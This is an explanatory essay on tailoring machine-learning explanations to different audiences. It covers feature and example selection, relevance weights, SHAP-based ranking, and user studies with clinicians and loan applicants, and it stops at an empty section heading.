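# Choosing which features and training examples to show in a model explanation for a given audience

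## What it means to choose the content of an explanation

Many computer systems that read scans, score loan applications or suggest diagnoses learned their task from past cases rather than from written rules. They often give answers without reasons, and researchers in explainable AI have developed methods to describe why a system gave a particular answer. A full description would usually be far too long to read, so a person or a program has to choose which part to show, and the right choice depends on the reader. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a medical review, gives a typical example: an endoscopist may need to see where the lesion is, a pathologist may want traceable tissue evidence, and a patient needs to hear in plain language what the result means and whether it changes the options.

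*Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning* (Schneider and Handali, 2019) gives an example of such a choice. A hypothetical system diagnoses diseases and explains its diagnoses by pointing to examples from thousands of past patients. If a paediatrician asks why it gave one of her patients a certain diagnosis, the system might pick examples of children over adults.

They do not argue for this choice, but it is easy to see why a paediatrician would want to compare her patient with other children. A resting pulse of 120 is normal for a toddler but worrying in an adult, so if she were shown adults, she would have to adjust every figure for age. But the system may have learned to diagnose this disease mostly from adults. In that case, examples of children would be easy for her to interpret but would give her a poor idea of where the diagnosis came from.

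### The basic terms

A model here is a program that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction, such as the probability that a child has pneumonia. Each kind of fact, such as age, temperature, breathing rate or a blood test result, is a feature. Training examples are past cases with known answers, and training adjusts the model until its predictions for those cases come close to the answers. The audience is the person or group who will read the explanation (Schneider and Handali use the term "explainee").

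*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* defines an explanation as a simplified representation of how feature values affect the prediction. One common way to simplify is feature attribution, which assigns a number to each feature. For example, an attribution of +0.15 for temperature means that a child's fever raised the predicted probability by 15 percentage points from a baseline. A negative number means that the feature lowered it.

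An example-based explanation shows cases instead of the numbers an attribution gives. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, point out that these cases can play different roles. One past patient may resemble the present one, another may be typical of everyone with the disease, and a third may have had an unusually large effect on the model during training. A reader who is not told why a past patient is shown can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Readers can misread even a simple resemblance. If two objects are both red and round, a person may think the colour matters when the model uses the shape.

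Schneider and Handali also list surrogate models, which are simple models fitted to imitate a complicated one, and explanations that show a model's internals, such as the branches of a decision tree.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does. One can measure a surrogate's fidelity directly by counting how often it gives the same prediction as the model. Fidelity doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. If the model diagnoses pneumonia in a healthy child because of a smudge on the X-ray, a faithful explanation cites the smudge. An explanation that cites the child's cough is more plausible but less faithful. The chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, from Christoph Molnar's online book on interpretable machine learning, states that a low-fidelity explanation is useless for explaining the model. It lists comprehensibility as a separate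 property that is hard to measure and depends on the audience. Choosing content is difficult mostly because we want explanations to be both faithful and comprehensible.

### Three properties a designer can adjust

Schneider and Handali name three properties of an explanation that a designer can fit to the audience. Complexity is the number of elements and of relationships among them, for example how many features or past patients are listed, or how deep the decision tree goes. "Prioritization of decision information" means selecting which features, relationships between features or examples to include. Presentation is the form, such as numbers or colours, sentences or logical rules.

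Choosing the content of an explanation means deciding which features and training examples it shows. This choice can completely change a reader's conclusion, even when the explanation's length and form stay the same. For example, two lists in the same layout could each accurately name three features behind the same diagnosis. One names fever, cough and breathing rate, and the other names the season, the postcode and the clinic that took the blood sample. A doctor who saw only the first list would probably think the model sensible, while a doctor who saw only the second would wonder whether the model had learned anything about illness.

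The properties overlap somewhat. Cutting a list from ten features to three lowers its complexity, but it also means choosing which seven to drop.

Presentation can have large effects of its own. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) gave 122 participants explanations of recommendations, each consisting of six fixed sentences, and varied only the order. Participants answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order was derived from their own earlier written interpretations of similar situations, 66.0% when it was derived from another participant's profile, 63.9% when it was derived from the population's, and 73.0% when a language model set it using the participant's profile. This is one study, and it tested recommendations rather than diagnoses. Still, anyone comparing two selections of features should keep the arrangement constant, or they may mistake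 an effect of the arrangement for an effect of the selection.

Before choosing features or examples, an organisation needs to decide which types of explanation people need. The ICO's *Select priority explanations*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, asks organisations to choose among types such as the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, and how safe or fair the system is. For a system that helps radiologists find cancer in scans, the guidance puts rationale and responsibility first and adds safety and performance because the setting is medical. Choosing features or past patients to show is mostly part of explaining the rationale, so a better list of symptoms doesn't help a parent who wants to know who will answer for a mistake.

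### Selecting features and selecting examples

Schneider and Handali apply prioritisation to what they call the feature space and the input space. Feature-space selection means choosing which features, or relations between features, an explanation presents. For example, a doctor sees oxygen saturation and breathing rate but not the other forty measurements. Input-space selection means choosing which example cases an explanation presents or draws on, such as showing a paediatrician three earlier children and no adults.

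An explanation can draw on selected examples without showing them. Suppose a hospital explains its model through a surrogate, a small decision tree fitted to the model's answers. If the engineers fit the tree only to the model's answers for children, they have made an input-space selection, although the finished explanation contains no patients. Such a tree might imitate the model well on children and badly on adults. That could be acceptable for a paediatrician, provided someone tells her. As Schneider and Handali observe, a designer can also select features twice, first by limiting which ones the tree may use and then by showing only some of those it did use.

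Each kind of selection can also help with the other. Schneider and Handali suggest choosing examples that best cover the features relevant to the audience, so a doctor who relies on breathing rate would see past patients whose breathing rates are informative.

In Schneider and Handali's medical examples, features are facts about the patient, such as temperature and age, that exist before any model does. But "feature" and "feature space" now have a second, very common meaning. A neural network turns its input into long lists of intermediate numbers on the way to an answer, and many researchers call this internal representation a feature space. Poché and colleagues use the phrase this way when they discuss where to measure the similarity of two cases. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, the features themselves are inside the network. Barez,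 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat them as units of representation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that the word is used for at least four internal objects: single neurons, directions in the space of a network's activations, elements of a dictionary that a second network learns from those activations, and nodes in a circuit.

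### Selecting, rewording and retraining

People use "personalised explanation" to mean three different things. A designer can show the audience different facts about the same model, word the same facts differently, or train a different model that is easier for this audience to follow.

Schneider and Handali call the first approach post-hoc personalisation, since it begins after training has finished. It can change an explanation's complexity and presentation as well as its content. Its advantage is that the paediatrician, the parent and the engineer all receive accounts of the same model, so each account can be checked against that model. In Schneider and Handali's example, a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, marks a bird's body. A version for people who identify birds by their heads emphasises the eyes and beak. Schneider and Handali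 say this second map may be inappropriate for lack of fidelity if the model would not reach the same answer by relying mainly on the head. That seems too cautious, because a map that attributes to the head a decision based on the body is wrong about the model, even if its audience is comfortable with it.

Language models now do most of the rewording of explanations. *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes up the output of an explanation method to suit a user's style preferences, which it updates from the user's feedback. Separate checks then test whether the text reports the numbers faithfully and includes all the information. If those checks work, two readers get the same facts in different prose, which is useful but differs from choosing which facts each reader gets.

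Rewording alone may also do little to suit an explanation to its audience. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model adapted explanations of task plans for AI experts, domain experts and non-experts, and participants then tried to identify the audience for each text. In the construction case study, they matched 49.8% of the explanations correctly. The study concludes that outside readers cannot always detect personalisation, particularly when the content stays highly technical. This is weak evidence about comprehension, because participants were judging who a text was for, not whether they understood it. But it is consistent with the suspicion that a friendlier tone will not help a parent understand a list of laboratory values.

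The third act is built-in personalisation, in which the audience's needs shape the model's training. Schneider and Handali call this "intrinsic", but Poché and colleagues use that word for something else and call models that are explainable by construction "by-design". Schneider and Handali describe work by Ross and colleagues in which experts annotated what ought to count in each image, and training penalised a network for relying on anything else. Separate annotations for each audience would produce separate networks. Schneider and Handali also suggest training a model only on data that the audience knows. For the paediatrician, that would mean deleting the adults from the training data, which is a much bigger step than leaving them out of the explanation because it could change the diagnoses themselves.

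Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, make the best case for doing it anyway. Post-hoc explanations only approximate a complicated model, and adapting them to a user may pull them further from it. Their alternative is a type of model that is readable as it stands, because it adds up one curve per feature, with a few extra terms for pairs of features:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

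The curves together make up the whole model, so an explanation that shows all of them matches the model exactly. On many problems, many such models predict about equally well but use different features or differently shaped curves, which is the "Rashomon effect" of the title. A designer can then give each user the model that suits them.

To test this, Rosenberger and colleagues had 108 people play managers of a fictional bike-sharing company. They prepared 92 model configurations with comparable predictive performance. Some left out wind speed or the day of the week, and others had coarser curves or fewer paired terms. An algorithm tried configurations on each person in the personalised group and learned from how that person did. People ended up with different models, but personalisation had no significant effect on the quality of their insights or on how understandable they found the models.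 Interpretability was high in both groups, so there may have been little room to improve.

Even if the approach had worked, it would be awkward to use in a hospital. Two models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about a particular child, and a doctor and a parent discussing that child need a single prediction. Choosing the content of an explanation, in the strict sense, does not change the model or its prediction.

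### Why some selection is unavoidable

An explanation usually can't show every feature and training example because there are too many. According to Google's introduction to machine-learning terms, a sophisticated project could use millions of features. Even the modest diagnosis system stores records of thousands of patients, more than any doctor will read between appointments.

People do not explain things to each other in full either. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviewed social science findings and concluded that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event, and instead pick one or two causes in a biased way. *Selective Explanations* (2023) criticizes current explanation techniques because they mostly lack this selectivity. It says people select because the whole chain of reasoning is often too large to comprehend.

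*Explainable AI* (2017) allows that some models may be simple enough for selection to add nothing, or that a good picture could show many causes at once, but it argues for selection when there are more than a handful of causes. An explanation of a model with four features, for example, can list all four.

A designer who relies on a software default is still choosing what an explanation shows. Software that prints the five largest attributions, for example, selects features by a fixed rule that ignores whether the reader has heard of them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that relevance should depend on the recipient's interests and expectations as well as on statistical weight, and that an informative explanation should not consist entirely of things the recipient already believes. This standard is reasonable, but it also allows a designer to leave out features the audience would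 find strange, which are sometimes the ones that reveal a broken model.

Schneider and Handali's framework does not establish how far to go in that direction. It comes from a narrative literature review, which they used to build a set of concepts and then sort 21 earlier works. They ran no experiment to test the question, and no paediatrician was actually shown the examples of children or adults. The review is good evidence of what researchers had tried by early 2019, and its findings are discouraging. Most work that adapted the choice of features to the reader came from recommender systems, where the model already holds data on its users, and researchers rarely set out to collect information from the people who would read the explanations.

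## Finding out what the audience knows and uses

Before a hospital can fit explanations to its doctors and to parents, it has to learn about both groups. Schneider and Handali divide what it can learn into people's prior knowledge, the information they use to decide, their preferences, and why they want the explanation.

Prior knowledge includes knowledge of the task and knowledge of machine learning, and many people have one without the other. A paediatrician knows what a raised C-reactive protein level (a sign of inflammation in the blood) suggests in a feverish child, but she may never have heard of an attribution. The engineer who maintains the model probably understands attributions but not C-reactive protein. Not everyone wants the shortest explanation. Schneider and Handali cite earlier work suggesting that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to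 a smaller, more opaque one.

Decision information is what a person relies on when she does the model's task herself. Schneider and Handali point out that two doctors may use different symptoms to diagnose the same disease. To diagnose pneumonia in a child, one might count breaths and look for skin drawing in between the ribs, while the other checks oxygen saturation and whether the child is still drinking. Each knows what the other's signs mean, so a test of medical knowledge wouldn't show which signs each one uses. Doctors can also rely on different past patients. A doctor who once missed a pneumonia that began as a stomach ache may give that case more weight than any textbook case.

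Preferences concern matters such as length, format and style of reasoning. A doctor on a night shift may want one sentence and one similar patient, while her colleague wants the full table. Schneider and Handali note that preferences can strongly affect whether someone accepts an explanation without affecting how well she understands it. Designers should probably respect these preferences, but a user's liking an explanation is not evidence that she understood it.

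Purpose is what the person will do with the explanation. A doctor may be deciding whether to overrule the model, while a parent wants to know what would lower the child's risk. In *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) tested how much purpose matters. They showed people a prediction of heart-disease risk, gave them the goal of understanding, changing or keeping it, and let them choose follow-up questions. The choices overlapped across goals, but the researchers thought they differed enough to justify tailoring explanations to the goal. Under every goal, the most popular question was what would have to change to get a specific different prediction.

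Many people who wanted to keep a low risk asked which changes would not affect the prediction. For one 45-year-old non-smoker, the answer listed blood pressure, weight and diabetes among the factors that could change, one at a time, without affecting the result. An ordinary list of the largest attributions would probably leave those factors out. So readers with different goals can need nearly opposite selections of features, even for the same model and patient.

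Schneider and Handali also list persuasion among the purposes, which is more worrying. If a hospital mainly wants parents to accept a treatment, it has a reason to show the features that will convince them, whether or not the model relied on those features.

### Asking, watching, sorting and inferring

Decision information is often tacit knowledge, which people use but struggle to put into words. A doctor can easily say whether she has worked with machine learning or why she wants an explanation, but she may find it much harder to say what worried her about a child she saw across the waiting room.

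Interviews and questionnaires work well for learning what people can put into words. They can take only a few minutes, and people control what they disclose. But a doctor asked which symptoms she uses may recite clinical guidelines instead of describing her own habits.

Watching people do the task reveals more about those habits, including some tacit knowledge. An observer can sit in silently or ask the doctor to think aloud as she works through a case. Schneider and Handali cite a version for images, in which people sharpened the parts of a picture that were important to them. Observation takes both the observer's and the doctor's time, and in a real clinic it exposes patients' private information. Invented cases avoid the privacy problem but leave out whatever the doctor would pick up from seeing the child.

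In sorting exercises, people do an artificial version of the task. In a repertory grid, the interviewer selects a set of cases, presents three at a time, and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. Given three feverish children, the doctor might say that two were working hard to breathe and the third was only hot. She has named a distinction she uses, "effort of breathing", without describing her method in general. More sets of three bring out more distinctions, and some of them may match no feature in the model, which is useful to know before explaining the model to her. The exercise is tedious, but it reveals only how the doctor thinks, and it can use anonymised or invented patients.

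The remaining approach is to infer what people use from what they have already done. A program can look for patterns in a doctor's past diagnoses, search history or mouse movements. In an image task, it can estimate her expertise from the labels she gives. This can reveal tacit knowledge, and Schneider and Handali count the effort as zero when the data already exist for some other reason. However, past decisions show which facts accompanied a diagnosis, not which ones the doctor used. Breathing rate and oxygen saturation tend to become abnormal together, so a program may infer that she relied on one when she looked only at the other.

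It is also the worst method for privacy, since a log of a doctor's diagnoses also records her mistakes. Schneider and Handali warn that even anonymous data can violate privacy if the wrong people obtain it. They also cite a consumer survey in which the people least willing to share personal information placed the most value on transparency about information. If patients are similar, a hospital that tailors explanations only to people who share their data may do the least for those who care most about what the system is doing.

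### The Feature Understandability Scale

Most of these methods produce notes rather than numbers, but *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for scoring how well a group of people say they understand each feature. Its motivating example is a loan refusal that cites low "income" and low "character". Most applicants know what income is but may not know what the lender means by character.

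The researchers drafted items from earlier research, interviewed six experts, held two focus groups with five laypeople in total, and asked 89 people in a pilot study whether the wording was clear. This left 28 candidate items. They then recruited 1,440 adults from six English-speaking countries through an online panel. Each person rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, such as total cholesterol, tumour stage, credit score and a personality score. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

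Rossberg and colleagues used half of the participants for exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. They used the other half to check that the same groups appeared in new data. The result was an eight-item questionnaire for numerical features and a nine-item one for categorical features, each with two subscales:

| Subscale | Items | Sample item |
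|---|---|---|
| Understanding and Measurement | 5 (numerical), 6 (categorical) | "I know what this feature represents." |
| Feature-Outcome Relation | the same 3 in both | "I think that the feature is important for the outcome." |

Two subscales fitted the new data much better than one. On a common index of fit, where 0.90 or more is acceptable, the two-subscale versions scored 0.989 (numerical) and 0.991 (categorical), while a single scale for numerical features scored 0.865. On another index, the two-subscale numerical version scored 0.092, above the usual limit of 0.08. Rossberg and colleagues attribute this to the small number of items and the type of data. They may well be right, but as they acknowledge, the two-subscale structure needs to be replicated in a new sample. They also didn't check whether people give the same answers a month later.

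Validation here means that the answers are consistent with each other. It doesn't show that people who score high understand the feature, because when participants said they knew what total cholesterol measures, nobody asked them to explain it.

The Feature-Outcome Relation subscale has a bigger problem. During the focus groups, one participant suggested asking whether a feature was fair, so that people could object to things like postcodes in mortgage decisions. Rossberg and colleagues decided that fairness had nothing to do with understanding and left the idea out. Yet the final questionnaires include "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome", along with an item on whether the feature should be used at all. Someone who understands how a postcode affects a mortgage decision but objects to it would score low on both. A designer who used the total score to choose what to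 show would then tend to leave the postcode out of the explanation, and applicants would not find out about the feature they most object to.

It would be safer to measure understanding with only the Understanding and Measurement subscale, and to treat a low score on the other subscale as a reason to look at the feature more closely. But the final version has no items about knowing how a change in a feature's value would change the outcome, although the focus groups led to drafts of such items. A parent could therefore score high on a blood marker without knowing whether a high value makes pneumonia more or less likely.

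The scale is still the most careful tool of its kind, and it is quick to fill in: participants took 9.5 minutes on average to rate three features on the longer draft. But a model with 40 numerical features would need 320 answers, so a hospital would have to split the features among many people. It is less clear whether the scores improve explanations. A follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), used them to select features and found a higher average rating, but the difference was not significant.

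### What doctors say, and what they want to hear

Asking doctors to explain a diagnosis can also show what information they use. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, gave eight physicians from two German hospitals short reports on ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The physicians chose between an epileptic seizure, a faint and a psychogenic seizure (one with a psychological cause), and wrote their own explanations before seeing any from the computer.

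The physicians most often wrote that the case was typical of the diagnosis. The next most common patterns were ruling out the alternatives and listing symptoms, and many explanations combined two of these. The symptom lists were short and similar but not identical. For one patient who had fainted, two physicians noted that the episodes came only while the patient was standing or walking. One added that there were provoking factors and that lying down could interrupt an episode, and the other that sitting down helped.

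These physicians most often said that a patient was "typical", which a list of features leaves out. The word is useful between colleagues because both already have a typical patient in mind, but someone making the same point to a parent would have to describe or show that patient.

Liedeker and colleagues then showed the physicians computer-generated explanations in three forms. One named two features that supported the diagnosis, another described what would have led to a different diagnosis, and the third ruled out alternative diagnoses. The physicians found the supporting features the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They gave the third form low ratings, although they had often ruled out alternatives themselves, and most would not have used any of the three forms to explain the case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information on how reliable the explanations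 were or how certain the prediction was. They also disliked getting the same forms for every patient, however easy or difficult the case.

These ratings may be somewhat too high for the supporting features. Medical experts had drawn up a list of features in advance, and when the two most influential features were not on it, Liedeker and colleagues replaced them with less influential ones from the list. This probably made the explanations more plausible to physicians, but it made them less faithful to the model.

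In the Dutch design study *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) asked doctors directly what they wanted. Six paediatricians, averaging almost 19 years' experience, read about an invented seven-year-old called Miriam, and all six suspected ADHD. They rated how important 18 pieces of information would be when explaining the diagnosis to a colleague or to Miriam's mother. They then rated 20 pieces of information that a diagnosis system might give them.

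All six doctors wanted to know what information the system had used, what supported and contradicted the diagnosis, how certain it was, what would make it more certain, which other diagnoses were possible, and how well the system had done on similar patients. But not all of them thought it important to mention contradicting evidence in their own explanations. A designer who copied doctors' explanations might therefore leave out evidence that doctors want from the system.

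The paediatricians' wishes barely depended on whether the system agreed with them. Maruf and colleagues got a different result in a study of predictions about nursery places and telephone customers. Explanations that addressed a possible conflict between the prediction and what one would expect were especially valuable to people who had expected a different outcome. The two results may be compatible, since the paediatricians rated items on a list while Maruf's participants judged finished explanations. Either way, it takes little effort to record what readers expect before showing them the prediction.

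The paediatricians also expected that, after some time with the system, they would care less about similar cases and what information it had used, but would still want to see the evidence on both sides and the certainty. None of them was familiar with such systems, so this is only a guess, but it suggests that a profile from the first week shouldn't be permanent.

### Groups or individuals

Writing one explanation for doctors and another for parents is much easier than keeping a profile of every reader. Group averages also need fewer answers from each person and work for someone who has just joined the hospital. Schneider and Handali cite research suggesting that people sometimes act according to the values of their social group, so a group label may predict behaviour quite well in some situations. They also call categories like "expert" and "non-expert" a possibly crude form of personalisation,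 because expertise has several dimensions.

The Dutch paediatricians show that a person's role is a crude guide to what information they consider important in an explanation. They had the same job, worked in the same region and agreed on the diagnosis. Yet one gave a median importance of 4 out of 5 to information about how the diagnosis would change if the facts were different, and another gave it 2. Average ratings differed only slightly between explaining to a colleague and explaining to a parent. The paediatricians sensibly rated a description of the condition and its prevalence as more important for a parent, and alternative diagnoses as more important for a colleague.

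This is not a fair test of the label "parent", though, because Schoonderwoerd and colleagues asked doctors, not parents, what parents should hear. Individual ratings are also noisy, so some apparent personal preferences may be chance. When the same six doctors later rated mock-up screens containing the same information, their importance ratings differed from their earlier ones by 0.85 points on average. That is nearly a full point on a five-point scale on which most ratings were already high, although Schoonderwoerd and colleagues call it relatively strong consistency.

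A reasonable compromise is to use group averages for prior knowledge, where shared training makes people similar, and to collect information about decisions from individuals when the stakes justify the effort. Purpose is easy to ask about each time, and the same doctor's purpose may change from day to day. Readers can set preferences such as length themselves. The bike-sharing experiment, in which personalised models brought no significant gain, is a reason not to assume that any of these traits predict who benefits from a tailored explanation.

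### Turning answers into weights

To use any of this in a program, a designer needs a relevance weight for each feature, a number from 0 to 1. For a five-point questionnaire, the simplest conversion is

w = (m − 1) / 4

where m is the average answer. An average of 1 becomes 0, 3 becomes 0.5 and 5 becomes 1. In the data from Rossberg and colleagues, answers to "I know what this feature represents" averaged 4.03 for numerical features and 3.56 for categorical ones, which gives weights of about 0.76 and 0.64.

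Observing people gives each feature a weight that measures how much they use it rather than how well they understand it. If a doctor thinks aloud through 20 cases and mentions breathing rate in 15 of them, its weight could be 15/20 = 0.75. If she mentions the season in one, its weight is 0.05. A program can also compute weights from her past diagnoses by fitting a simple model to them and dividing each feature's influence by the largest influence.

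It is better to keep understanding and use separate than to average them. The doctor understands the season perfectly but hardly uses it, and an average of around 0.5 would hide both facts. Understanding is usually the better guide for a parent, who doesn't diagnose anyone, and use is the better guide for a doctor who wants to compare the model's reasoning with her own. An engineer looking for faults may want the features that no doctor would use, so for him a high weight could be a reason to leave a feature out.

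Group averages can mislead. If half of the parents answer 1 and half answer 5, the weight is 0.5, which describes none of them. The designer should keep the spread of answers along with the average, and consider splitting the group when the spread is large.

If nobody asked about a feature, its weight is missing, which is different from a weight of 0. If the software treats a missing weight as 0, the explanation will leave out whatever the interviewers didn't think to ask about, including any odd pattern the model learned.

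## Choosing which features to show

Relevance weights and attributions often differ. A diagnosis model may rely mostly on a blood marker that a parent has never heard of, and hardly at all on the fever that made her bring the child in. Whoever writes the explanation has to decide whether to tell the parent about the blood marker, the fever or both.

### From attributions to a short list

The designer starts by computing attributions for the case. A popular method, SHAP, begins with a baseline prediction, adds the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. Because these changes can depend on the order in which features are added, SHAP averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

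Suppose a bank's model uses only an applicant's debts and missed payments to predict the probability that he will fail to repay a loan. The baseline is 0.20. Adding the debts first raises the prediction to 0.30, and adding the missed payments then raises it to 0.44. In the other order, the missed payments raise it to 0.26 and the debts then raise it to 0.44. The debts add 0.10 or 0.18, depending on the order, so their attribution is the average, +0.14. The missed payments add 0.14 or 0.06, so their attribution is +0.10. The two attributions sum to 0.24, the difference between the baseline and the final prediction. LIME, another common method, fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour near the case and uses the weights as attributions, which need not sum to that difference.

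Next, the designer groups features that describe the same thing. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which customers would leave a telephone company, and their software split the type of contract into several yes-or-no features. Because these features were not grouped, one explanation used two of its five places to list a customer's contract as not month-to-month and also not one-year. A person would just say that the customer has a two-year contract.

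With SHAP this is easy to fix, because the designer can add up the attributions of the yes-or-no features and show one total. The total would still be correct and the reader would lose only some detail, although Rossberg and colleagues worry that combining categories would make explanations less faithful. A bigger danger is that attributions within a group can cancel out. If two features have attributions of +0.06 and −0.05, their total is +0.01 and the group will probably drop off the list, although both features mattered. Leaving such features separate is safer.

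The designer then puts each group into the audience's terms. Rossberg and colleagues asked 54 people to rate features with the Feature Understandability Scale, and participants rated "hearing (left)" the hardest to understand in a set of medical measurements. Since hearing is a familiar concept, the researchers suspect that participants didn't know the measurement scale. A feature with a low rating may therefore need a better label or a unit rather than removal. One of the researchers' own sample explanations cites a customer's "tenure of 6487.79" without a unit.

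Rewording should come before ranking because it changes the relevance weights. The designer then ranks the groups, keeps the top k, and tells the reader what was left out. No value of k is correct in general. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* uses five features to keep the text short, which is a sensible guess. The note about what was left out can be short, for example: "These three factors account for about 75% of the total effect. The largest one not listed is your number of recent credit applications."

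### A simple ranking rule

The following rule is only an illustration and does not come from any published method. For a feature with attribution a and relevance weight w,

score = |a| × w

The rule uses the absolute value so that features that lowered the prediction can also make the list. The designer shows the k features with the highest scores and reports

coverage = (sum of |a| for the features shown) / (sum of |a| for all features)

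Here are invented numbers for the same loan applicant, now with six features. The baseline is still 0.20, and the model predicts 0.52.

| Feature | Attribution | Relevance weight for applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | +0.14 | 0.50 | 0.070 |
| Missed payments | +0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Credit utilisation | +0.09 | 0.40 | 0.036 |
| Recent credit applications | +0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |
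| Income | −0.04 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| Years at current address | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The absolute attributions sum to 0.44. The top three features by attribution alone are debt-to-income ratio, missed payments and credit utilisation, and their coverage is 0.33/0.44, or 75%. Ranking by score replaces credit utilisation with income and lowers coverage to 64%. Applicants understand income perfectly, but it mattered less than half as much as credit utilisation and may be harder for them to change.

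If the bank replaces the label "credit utilisation" with "how much of your card limit you have used", and a new survey gives the new label a weight of 0.8, the feature's score doubles to 0.072. The feature then returns to the list in second place, and coverage goes back to 75%.

Multiplying attributions by weights could hide the feature that shows a model is broken if nobody checks the result. A feature with a weight of 0 never appears, however large its attribution, and one with a weight of 1 ranks above a feature that has four times its attribution but a weight of 0.2. One safeguard is to always show the feature with the largest attribution. Another is to set a minimum coverage, such as 70%, and add features until the list reaches it.

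Schneider and Handali's more cautious suggestion is to favour the audience's features when features tie in importance. Exact ties are rare, so a designer would have to set a tolerance. Suppose the bank lets a feature just below the cut replace the last one above it if their attributions are within 0.01. With three features, this changes nothing, because the third-largest attribution is 0.09 and the fourth is 0.05. With four, income replaces recent credit applications, and coverage falls only from 86% to 84%. The swap lowers the total attribution shown by at most 0.01, whereas weighting has no such limit.

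Tie-breaking barely helps when the model relies mostly on obscure features. It still seems a better default than weighting if the designer has already tried to reword those features. Weighting makes more sense when a plain label still confuses the audience and the designer enforces a minimum coverage.

Schneider and Handali use their bird image as an example of tie-breaking, but they also say the body contributed most to the decision, in which case the head and the body were not tied. If they had been tied, emphasising the head would be a fair choice between two equally good explanations.

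### From expert systems to selective explanations

Researchers were already trying to fit explanations to their readers in the days of expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules written by people. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), who worked at Stanford on programs that gave doctors medical advice, wanted different types of users to get appropriate explanations. According to their paper, *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, a program can do this only if it knows what is complex and what is important, and it does better if it also has a classification of the causal mechanisms behind its rules. The program could then choose which reasoning steps to show based on their complexity and importance and the user's expertise. For example, a specialist might not need a simple step that a student would need to follow the reasoning.

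Attributions now replace the importance ratings, and relevance weights roughly combine complexity with expertise. But the steps an expert system shows are ones it carried out, while an attribution summarizes how a model behaves. A designer working with attributions therefore has to consider whether they are right as well as which ones to show.

Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, list four uses of explanations: finding errors while building a system, assuring users that its reasoning is logical, persuading them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teaching them. These uses can require showing very different features.

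*Selective Explanations* bases three criteria for choosing features on this kind of difference. Relevance favours features the reader considers important to the task. Abnormality favours features that would surprise her, which helps an engineer find faults. Changeability favours features she could change. For a refused loan applicant, this might mean showing the number of credit inquiries rather than income, because making fewer inquiries is easier than earning much more.

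The two experiments in *Selective Explanations* tested only relevance. The researchers trained a model to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative, using just 200 training examples so that it would make mistakes. It was right 85.2% of the time. For each review, LIME identified the ten words that most influenced the prediction. The screen highlighted these words in blue if they pointed to a positive review and in red if they pointed to a negative one.

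In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews with the model's help, in three groups of about 40. One group saw the ordinary highlights. The other two groups first went through ten other reviews. People in one of these groups wrote down the words they considered important, and people in the other said whether they agreed with each word the model had highlighted. The researchers used each person's answers to train a second, small model that predicted which words that person would find relevant in new reviews. If it predicted that the person would find a highlighted word irrelevant, the word turned grey but stayed visible, so that people could still see what had influenced the first model's prediction.

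People who saw filtered highlights found the AI more useful. They also felt they understood it better, though this was borderline for the group that wrote down words (p = 0.05). However, they did not judge the reviews more accurately, and the group that wrote down words did slightly worse. Filtering seemed to make people a little faster, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06). Both groups found the task more mentally demanding, probably because of the ten extra reviews.

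The accuracy result is hard to interpret because everyone judged the same 20 reviews and most of the mistakes were on two of them. Filtering reduced errors on those two and increased errors on the others. The group that wrote down words also provided worse input for the filter. People who only had to agree or disagree endorsed 51.9 different words on average.

The second experiment fixed some of these problems. The researchers trained a single filter on the majority vote of the agree-or-disagree answers from the first experiment, so the 161 new participants gave no input to it. Some participants judged randomly drawn reviews, and others judged the original 20. For each set of reviews, one group saw filtered highlights and another saw the ordinary ones.

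On the random reviews, people with filtered highlights made better decisions and were less likely to go along with the model when it was wrong. They again felt they understood the model better. This is good evidence for choosing features for a group but no evidence for choosing them for each individual, because everyone who saw filtered highlights got the same filter. Individual input did seem to make people find the AI more useful, which the researchers link to the chance to give input and have some control.

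The decisions improved because, when the model was wrong, the filter tended to grey out the words that had misled it, so more of the remaining highlights pointed to the right answer. People could therefore partly tell from the highlights what the panel would have thought of the review. This helps people judge a review correctly, but it doesn't show that they understand the model. The experiments measured understanding only by whether people felt they understood the model. They also used reviews deliberately chosen so that the model was wrong on half of them. In normal use it would be wrong on about 15%, so the filter would have far fewer mistakes to catch.

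The method also depends on the people giving input knowing the task. Most adults can tell which words make a film review negative, but most parents can't tell which measurements point to pneumonia. A filter built from parents' answers might grey out the blood marker that led to the right diagnosis. *Selective Explanations* acknowledges that the benefit may disappear when the people giving input know little about the task, and suggests asking experts. For parents, this would mean using doctors' answers to decide what is relevant and parents' answers to decide how to word it.

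### Selecting understandable features before training

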